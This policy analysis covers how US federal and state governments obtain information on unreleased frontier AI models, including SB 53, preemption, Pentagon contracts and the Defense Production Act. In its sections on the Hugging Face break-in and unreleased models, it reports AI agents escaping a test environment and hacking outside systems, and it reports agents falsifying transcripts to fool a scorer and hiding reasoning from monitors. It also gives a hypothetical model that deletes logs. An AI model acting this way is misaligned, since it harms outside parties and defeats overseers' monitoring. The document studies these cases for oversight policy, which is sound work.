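Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that its models were not reliable enough for certain uses. Hegseth replied that other vendors had never raised the subject. Sales teams that hear this will learn to keep quiet about their products' weaknesses, so officials may hear less about failure modes from the people who know them best. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. CCIA, a technology trade association, also complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling adds to contractors' uncertainty. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in asking for a rehearing, argued that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

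Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues the other side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a tool the military depends on. This is a fair point about terms of use, since a commander cannot plan around a supplier's future objections. It gives less support to excluding vendors as a way of getting information, because a vendor can accept every lawful use and still disclose nothing about its next model.

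The threat of losing contracts might work better if the government tied it to a specific disclosure. The June memorandum does this for changes to systems already in use. A vendor that wants to keep its contracts will probably comply, since telling an agency about an update is a small burden.

### When the customer is also the examiner

Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before the department can exclude a supplier. Michael himself wrote the four-page assessment of Anthropic, dated 2 March, while he was still negotiating the contract. The department said his office had taken over these assessments for AI in a reorganization. Judge Lin ruled that this broke the department's rules.

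The NSA has a similar combination of roles. It reportedly began using Mythos in April, and under the June executive order its director decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered frontier models. An agency that depends on a model has a reason to want it approved quickly, and the June memorandum directs the same agencies to adopt the best models "without delay". But military users bear the consequences of a faulty model, so they may look harder for some flaws than an outside examiner would. They will look mainly for failures that would spoil a mission. Procurement offices have little reason to ask whether a company's staff are using an unreleased model to build its successor.

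Secrecy makes it difficult to check what the government learns through its contracts. Most of what is public about how the Pentagon tests Claude came out because Anthropic sued, and Anthropic did not see the documents behind its designation until then. Contracts with vendors that are not in a dispute with the government will rarely receive the same scrutiny. A developer that sells nothing to the government has no contractual obligations to it, however capable its models are.

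There is a good argument that contracts are still a better source of information than the reporting duty that ended in January 2025. That duty gave Commerce only companies' written answers. The Pentagon spent 18 months examining Anthropic, put Claude on its own networks and tested each version with prompts Anthropic could not see. For judging whether a particular model is safe to use, this is much better evidence than a questionnaire.

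Contracts could also require vendors to answer the questions that Commerce used to ask. The government needs no new statute to require a vendor, by contract, to report the start of any training run above a certain size or to say when the vendor's staff begin using a new model. Hegseth's January memorandum ordered one clause into every Pentagon AI contract, and he used that bargaining power to demand the right to use the models. The Pentagon could demand information in the same way, though any vendor could refuse and give up the business, as Anthropic did over the use of its models.

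## State reporting laws and federal preemption

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Developers cannot opt out as they could by declining a Pentagon contract, and the law applies even if they sell nothing to the government. The law does not clearly let the state forward the summaries to federal officials, who otherwise learn about these risks only when a company chooses to tell them. The Trump administration wants Congress to preempt, or override, state laws of this kind.

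### Who California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same threshold as Executive Order 14110, more than 10^26 operations, so it does not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The count includes operations used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later changes, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into separate runs, as it might have done under the Commerce Department's proposed rule.

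A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model it intends to take past the threshold. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it secures the weights of unreleased models, how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how it deals with a model that gets around oversight. The company must follow the framework. It may weaken the framework later, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not require a company to announce a training run, state its size or identify the cluster.

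Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. Under the law, deployment includes giving a model to another company to use, but not giving it to outsiders mainly for evaluation. A developer could lend a model to CAISI for testing without publishing the summary. If it gave the same model to 50 banks to protect their networks, it would have to publish the summary by that day, even if the model was not yet available to the public.

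Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could demand it later.

### The summaries on internal use

Every three months, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its frontier models internally. The company may propose another reasonable schedule in writing. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human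 oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

The word "any" could leave a gap, because a company that has assessed nothing has nothing to summarize. Section 4.2 of Biden's order had the same weakness with red-team tests. California partly closes the gap by requiring companies to explain in their public frameworks how they assess risk from internal use, and by fining companies that don't follow their own frameworks.

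The law does not specify what a summary must contain. A company could describe an unreleased model in detail, including its tasks and safeguards, or report only that it reviewed its internal systems and considered the risk low. The law does not expressly let Cal OES ask follow-up questions, a power Commerce would have had under its proposed rule. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. If each missing summary counts as one violation, a company that sent none for a year could be fined up to $4 million.

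### Where the reports can go

Cal OES must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The section on sharing lets Cal OES or the attorney general send incident reports and employees' warnings to the federal government, but it does not mention the summaries.

| Information | First recipient | Deadline | Can it reach federal agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of risk from internal use | Cal OES | Every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | The law gives no express permission |
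| Critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery | Yes, if the state decides to send it |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable police or public safety authority | 24 hours after discovery | Yes, directly, if the suitable authority is federal |
| Warning from a safety employee | Attorney general, a federal authority or a manager | None | Yes, directly or through the state |
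| Safety framework and deployment summary | The public | Framework reviewed yearly; summary due by deployment | Yes, officials can read them online |

The legislature may have left out the summaries deliberately, since they are the most commercially sensitive of these documents, or it may not have considered them. A federal agency could still ask California for a summary. The state's lawyers would have to decide whether a federal official has a "specific need to know" and weigh that against a legal duty to guard the files. SB 53 does not stop a company from sending CAISI a copy itself.

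The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a classified contract barred a company from discussing a particular model, the company could presumably omit that model from its summary.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

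Someone could therefore steal the weights of the country's most capable model without triggering an incident report, as long as nobody had yet been hurt. Biden's order required companies to report how they protected their weights, even if no incident had occurred.

The narrow definition mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. State officials said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI disclosed it anyway. A month later the company, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB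 53 after the hack*). This would cover a similar break-in, but not a model that tampered only with its developer's own systems.

### Employees who go to the government

SB 53 also protects employees who report concerns directly to a federal agency, if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The company may not punish them or use a confidentiality agreement to silence them. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

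This part of the law has no compute threshold for the model. An employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from any of the company's general-purpose models, including one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, which the company could omit from its summaries.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who runs the training cluster and notices something alarming may not qualify, because assessing risk is someone else's job. That engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law and so is less useful against a danger that no law forbids.

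### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she objected to broad obligations without enough detail and that the changes brought the act into line with California's. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* states that the act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York.

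The two laws still differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final version dropped the whistleblower protection and outside audits included in earlier drafts. But New York will have a specialized office in its Department of Financial Services, which is used to examining banks. The office can charge large developers for the cost of oversight, and the department can write further rules. Over time, this could make New York better informed than California, whose emergency office mainly receives what companies send.

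Illinois has also enacted a law with safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records.

### What companies have filed so far

There is no public count of the reports California has received. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries but gives no figures. A company on the default schedule should have sent three summaries by the end of September 2026, but the public cannot check whether any company did because California's public records law does not apply to the summaries.

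The first official information on incidents should come in 2027, when Cal OES must start publishing an annual report with anonymized totals. The legislature and the governor can see more, though CalMatters (2025) warns that even their copies may be redacted where companies claim trade secrets. The annual report will not cover the internal-use summaries, so the SB 53 disclosures with the most information about unreleased models will remain the least visible.

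Outsiders can check the published documents. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No enforcement action under SB 53 appears to have followed.

California has learned more about models in testing through an ordinary investigation than it is known to have learned through SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September and sued the company in November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering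 the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which both long predate frontier AI.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

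On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department set it up in January. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it found most burdensome and to use federal broadband money as leverage against states that had them. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

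An executive order cannot cancel a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and there is no federal statute on frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with. The December order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The commission does not appear to have adopted one, and its authority over AI developers could be challenged because they are not telephone or broadcasting companies.

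In March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework, a set of recommendations to Congress. It argued that states should not regulate AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It also opposed creating a new federal agency to write AI rules.

In June, a bipartisan pair of House members proposed a draft bill, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and it would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Congress has not enacted it. The three main frontier bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

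No court appears to have suspended SB 53 or ruled that federal law preempts it. The closest case concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI challenged it as forced speech and a threat to trade secrets, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to block it while the case continued. In April, the Justice Department's task force targeted Colorado instead, joining xAI's suit against the state's law on discrimination by AI systems. As of early December, SB 53 is in force, and companies that violate it risk a fine.

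### What preemption would remove

Opponents of preemption argue that it would end the only mandatory reports on internal use in the United States. They are right about the law, since the October instruction from the White House task force covers security incidents and sets no penalty, and CAISI's agreements are voluntary.

Federal agencies would immediately lose less than this suggests, since there is no public evidence that they have seen a single summary. They would lose the published frameworks and deployment summaries of any companies that stopped writing them. They could also lose SB 53's whistleblower protection, the part of the law that most directly helps a federal official learn about an unreleased model. Much would depend on the wording of the preemption. A ban on laws "targeting the development of AI models" might not stop Bonta's suit against OpenAI, because unfair competition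 and nuisance laws apply to any business.

Supporters of preemption reply that fifty sets of rules would burden developers and help China, but there are currently three, and New York rewrote its law to match California's. A company that has prepared a risk summary for California can send much the same document to New York. According to a California Assembly analysis, TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted changes to SB 53 before it passed. But OpenAI's August request for more regulation is hard to reconcile with the claim that the present law is a heavy burden. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an executive who points out that tougher rules could also hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors. That is a reasonable concern about new duties, but SB 53's main duties already exempt smaller companies.

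The burden could grow quickly, though. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new safety plans. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the resulting recommendations, which include independent testing during training, wider incident reporting, and state powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap AI that designs its own successors. None of this is law yet. If California, New York and Illinois each adopted a different cap, a developer could not comply with all three by sending each state the same document.

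The argument that frontier risk is a federal matter is also stronger for shutdowns than for reports. A governor who halted a model that the National Security Agency was using to defend military networks would be interfering with national defense, but a quarterly summary does not interfere with anything. Cal OES cannot judge whether a model contains secret information about nuclear weapons, while CAISI can with help from the Energy Department. That is a reason to send the summary to CAISI rather than abolish it, which would leave both offices without it.

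*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends state reporting as a way of gathering evidence. Policymakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait, so a law that produces information has value even if it restricts little. Ziosi et al. hope that California's experience will inform federal policy. A three-year ban passed in early 2027 would cut the experiment off just as its first annual report appeared. But almost all the evidence California has gathered so far is confidential, which weakens the case for it as a public experiment.

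### Filing once, with a federal body

SB 53 already lets companies follow a federal standard for incident reporting instead of California's, if Cal OES has designated it. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A company that declares it will follow the designated standard does not have to send California a copy of its incident reports. New York's new office will also be able to approve federal alternatives for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

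California can designate a federal guidance document as a standard that companies may opt into, even if the document carries no federal penalty. A company that opts in and then fails to meet the standard violates state law and can be fined up to $1 million.

Cal OES does not appear to have designated any federal standard as equivalent to the state's. The October instruction on security incidents comes closest, but a company can have a safety incident without a security breach, so the two standards may not be equivalent. The August framework for early access cannot be used for this purpose while its text is secret.

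The option does not extend to internal-use summaries, because it covers only the section of the law on incidents and the duty to send summaries is in the section before it. California's legislature could fix this with a short amendment letting a company file its summary with CAISI, provided that CAISI was willing to receive it and required at least as much as California does. Congress could get the same result by overriding state reporting duties only where a federal duty had already replaced them. Either change would answer the complaint about duplicate paperwork without ending the reports.

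### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a San Francisco company with $5 billion in revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses it only in-house. On Monday 1 February 2027, its staff discover that the model has been deleting logs to hide that it opened files containing another model's weights. Nobody was testing it for this. No one is hurt, but the company concludes that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

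| | State laws as enacted | Preemption with no replacement | A federal duty copied from California's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must receive a report | Cal OES by 16 February; New York by 4 February if its law applies | Nobody, under any clear legal duty | The chosen federal agency by 16 February |
| When CAISI could learn of it | When California forwards it, or earlier if the company or an employee calls | If the company volunteers it or an employee takes the risk | By 16 February, if CAISI is the agency |
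| Penalty for silence | Up to $1 million in California | None for failing to report | Up to $1 million, if Congress copied the fine |
| Safety employee who tells a federal agency | Protected by SB 53 | Possibly unprotected | Protected, if Congress copied that part too |
| What the public sees | An anonymized entry in a state report in 2028 | Nothing, unless someone leaks it | An anonymized entry in a federal report |

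Reporting under state law depends heavily on the company's own judgment. If its managers decided that the missing logs were a nuisance and not a sign of catastrophic risk, the company would not have to file an incident report. The episode might then appear in the next quarterly summary, or in a single sentence about monitoring problems, and California would have no clear authority to send that summary to the federal government. A safety employee who disagreed could still call CAISI or the attorney general.

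Under preemption, the company might decide that deleted logs are a security incident and tell the White House task force. Its lawyers could just as easily advise that there is nothing to report because no outsider broke in and no customer lost data. The employee would also be less protected, because California's general whistleblower law covers people who report violations of the law, and the company might no longer have committed one.

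If federal law required the company to report the incident, CAISI could ask for the checkpoint and the surviving logs in February, while the company still had both, and could bring in other agencies through its testing taskforce. CAISI would depend on the company's cooperation unless Congress also gave it the power to demand the material. California could designate the federal rule as equivalent, so the company would report the incident only once.

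## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in and other unreleased models

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI reportedly told the Trump administration about a day after working out that its models were responsible, but no federal rule seems to have required it to. Nothing public suggests that any federal official already knew about the main model involved.

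### The break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to see the models' full ability, as government testers often do. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. But the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

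The agents took passwords and private code from Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The break-in involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, from the family that went on general sale the same week. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI (2026) first called this second model a "pre-release model" on 21 July, but clarified a week later that it had never planned to release the model. The model therefore fell outside the June executive order's early-access window.

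### Who learned what, and when

Most of the dates before 21 July come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an unapproved message board, and agents were reaching the internet |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in the hacking test were probing the research network; staff let the test continue |
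| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Someone had taken over an internal software service; tests resumed two days later |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in, without naming its source |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The agent was OpenAI's |
| By 21 July | The Trump administration | OpenAI's account of the incident, contents unknown |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible |
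| 26 August | The public | Detailed reports from OpenAI and METR |
| 16 November | The public | California's lawsuit, with a count of other incidents |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know what another team had seen in May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. About eight weeks passed between the first signal and the briefing to the administration.

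The evidence for that briefing is limited. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026) cites one anonymous person who said OpenAI had briefed the administration before its public announcement. Two days after the announcement, a White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)).

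The public record shows little else about what the government knew. It does not show what Kratsios heard, whether he told the NSA or CAISI, or whether any agency examined the model before OpenAI locked away its weights that week. OpenAI's technical report lists the security firm CrowdStrike, two nonprofits and the maker of the flawed software among the organizations OpenAI worked with, but no US agency. CAISI's silence is weak evidence either way because officials had told it in June to stop publishing.

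Congress seems to have known only what was public. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing in a letter posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). The letter's footnotes cite OpenAI's blog post and press articles. Whether OpenAI gave the briefing is not public.

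In the August reports, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI had no federal obligation to report either fact, and officials would otherwise have had trouble finding them out.

### No duty to tell Washington

If the old reporting duty had still been in force, it might have revealed the research model. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but has not published the size of either training run. If the research model's run passed 10^26 operations, Commerce would have known that OpenAI was developing the model and how it protected the weights. But section 4.2 did not require companies to report accidents.

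The channels that existed in July 2026 did not cover the incident either. The public terms of CAISI's agreements concern testing and leave information sharing voluntary. The June memorandum on security agencies' contracts covers changes to systems those agencies already use. The White House framework for early access was two weeks from completion, and the final version had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Congress had passed no law on the subject, and the break-in did not meet California's definition of an incident.

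The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. OpenAI could argue that this requirement did not cover a research model it never put on the European market, though that argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol. No public record shows whether OpenAI filed a report.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that what policymakers learn about the break-in "depends on voluntary disclosure". It recommends that Congress ask whether OpenAI had any rule on when to notify law enforcement or the government. A similar break-in today would fall under the White House task force's October instruction to disclose security incidents, but that instruction names no penalty for failing to comply.

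Voluntary disclosure was quick in this case. A federal law could have copied California's deadline of 15 days after discovery and covered agents that escape a test. If the clock had started on 20 July, OpenAI's report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the actual briefing. If it had started around 26 May, when agents first got onto the internet and a team noticed, the report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the agents entered Hugging Face. A legal duty would have helped only if it had covered near misses and started the clock when any employee noticed one.

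OpenAI's candor in July is also weaker evidence than it looks. When the company contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face had also announced the attack on 16 July, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long.

California's complaint gives some idea of what companies disclose when no victim is already investigating. According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to the state but had published only 27 of them. Many of the others may have been minor, and the figures come from a party suing the company. But the state had to ask for the full count, and no federal agency is known to have asked.

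OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to reports the company had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### Three more companies

Anthropic's experience supports Pusateri's point. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that AI systems it was testing had hacked into three outside companies earlier in the year without anyone noticing. It found the cases by searching its test records after OpenAI's announcement. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, dates the break-ins between April and July, attributes them to badly configured test environments and mentions a temporary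 halt in training.

Anthropic was closer than OpenAI to having an obligation to report, because the June deal that ended the export controls it faced included a promise to report malicious activity. The promise could cover a model that hacks a stranger's network, but it was probably meant for customers who misuse the models. It isn't known whether Anthropic told Commerce about the three cases before it told the public.

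The Anthropic cases also show a limit of any reporting duty Congress could impose. For months, Anthropic could not report what its models had done because it did not know.

### Models the companies may never release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes a wider problem, based on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that proved difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others want to stop training new ones.

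The sources are anonymous, and people worried about a model are more likely than their colleagues to call a reporter. But in the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the gap. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. There is also public evidence of the models' strength, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

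If the companies keep their best models in-house, the 30-day window for government access will never open for those models, and federal officials will have to rely on invitations, leaks and any information California chooses to share.

Companies may also come to know less about their own models. After the break-in, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. METR found an early sign of this in July, when it reported that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated to try to fool the automatic scorer. Any resulting errors in a company's account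 would also mislead a government that relies on it.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

Both companies have given outsiders access on more generous terms than those of the August investigation, which two METR employees carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's power over what evaluators publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site and more than 1,000 transcripts, for events between 26 June and 13 July | May redact any non-public information, except the scope and terms |
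| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with access like an employee's | No veto, but may require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Embedded assessors, each with an agreed scope | May redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Details of the two later arrangements come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

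The August investigation was useful. OpenAI's first statement had described agents trying to steal test answers, but METR concluded that most were trying to understand the scoring. OpenAI invited the team back twice when METR pointed out gaps in the data. But OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded what its own staff had noticed in May. Its later handling of the incident was out of scope too, so METR could not examine who knew what inside the company. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. It acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

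METR has since argued for fuller independent investigations to determine whether misbehavior traces back to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that these might take weeks or months. METR suggests narrower early inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner.

Embedded evaluators could see much of what the government cannot, including models that will never go on sale. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed that a company's power to redact matters even when it promises to use that power narrowly.

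Nothing public suggests that any of these arrangements requires an evaluator to report anything to a federal agency. It is also unclear whether evaluators may report alarming findings on their own initiative. California's protection for safety employees probably doesn't cover METR's staff, since they do not work for Anthropic. Anthropic likens METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government and report to it. Federal officials can read the findings METR's staff publish when everyone else does, after any redactions, or ask the company for the rest.

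## Powers the government could still use to compel information

Several older laws let the federal government demand information that private companies have not published, and the repeal of Executive Order 14110 changed none of them. The broadest is section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Commerce used for its 2024 survey of AI developers. It is still available, but Congress has lately renewed the DPA for only a few months at a time, and the current renewal ends on 11 December 2026.

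### What section 705 allows

The U.S. Code section *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* lets the president obtain information from "any person", by regulation, subpoena or other means, as far as the president thinks necessary or appropriate to administer the Defense Production Act. Officials can require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added that the power covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

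Section 705 does not distinguish finished products from unfinished ones, so it can reach a model in training. An official could ask how many operations a training run has used so far, who can access the checkpoints, and what staff already use the model for. Commerce sent companies a questionnaire in 2024, but the law would also have let it inspect a data center or question an engineer under oath.

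Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no federal "or other responsible agency" already has adequate data. A developer that already reports to California or the European Commission might cite the second condition as a reason not to answer, but the argument is weak. California does not require developers' summaries to state the size of a training run, and the Commission appears to have no arrangement for passing developers' notices to the US government.

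A court can order a company that defies a subpoena to comply, and can hold it in contempt if it still refuses. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a leading developer, so contempt and the prison term are the main deterrents.

The Commerce Department can send a survey without a new presidential order because its authority comes from Executive Order 13603 of 2012, a standing order on defense preparedness. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained this when it adopted rules for its surveys in 2015. BIS regularly surveys ordinary industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing, according to a release that Newsroom America reposted.

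### How fast a survey can move

Under its survey rules, BIS sets the deadline in the letter that accompanies the questions. A company can ask for more time, but the request does not suspend the deadline, and extensions are generally for two weeks at most. A company that gives only totals when BIS asks for details has failed to comply. Private confidentiality agreements do not excuse a company from answering, so a cloud provider would have to describe a developer's cluster if BIS asked about it.

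BIS treats every answer as confidential, though the bureau's head can release one under power delegated by the president. BIS may excuse companies that have no physical presence in the United States or have been in business for less than a year. A developer that set up a new company for a secret project might ask to be excused on the second ground, though BIS would not have to agree.

Writing the questions is probably the slowest part of conducting a survey. Commerce took 88 days from the signing of Executive Order 14110 to its January 2024 survey, but it could now adapt that survey in days.

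The Paperwork Reduction Act could delay a survey by months, because agencies need clearance from the White House budget office before they put the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a general clearance for its surveys, which it moved to extend in 2025. The clearance assumes 28,000 respondents and 8 to 14 hours for each response. The Department of Commerce lists research, investment and technology capabilities among the survey subjects, which would cover much of what an official might want to know about a training run. But a survey as demanding as the proposed quarterly reports, at roughly 330 hours a company, would probably need its own clearance.

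### A study or a reporting regime?

In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation*, the conservative National Taxpayers Union called Biden's use of the DPA on AI an overreach. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center, stresses that worries about discrimination and lost jobs also drove Biden's order, which based its testing and reporting requirements on that Cold War defense law. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains more broadly that administrations of both parties have kept expanding the meaning of "national defense".

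The legal version of this objection depends on the difference between a study and a permanent duty to report. BIS defines a survey as a request for data to support a study and assessment of an industry or technology. The January 2024 questionnaire fits that definition well enough. Quarterly reports with no end date, plus a catch-all category of questions, look more like regulation of a commercial product, and Congress has never passed a law regulating frontier models.

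Supporters can reply that section 705 expressly mentions regulations, reports and the keeping of records, all of which suggest a continuing duty. A one-time study of an industry that changes every few months would be out of date before anyone finished it. The link to defense is also stronger than it was in 2023, since the Pentagon has run Claude on classified networks and a presidential memorandum now directs security agencies to adopt the best commercial models quickly. These arguments seem good for questions about the size of training runs and the protection of weights, but weaker for the catch-all category.

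No company is known to have challenged the 2024 survey, so no court has settled the matter. Courts generally enforce an agency's demand if the agency has authority to make it, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. This test, from the Supreme Court's 1950 *Morton Salt* decision, is easy to pass. But since the court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an unclear statute. A one-time survey would probably survive a lawsuit, but quarterly reporting would be a closer case.

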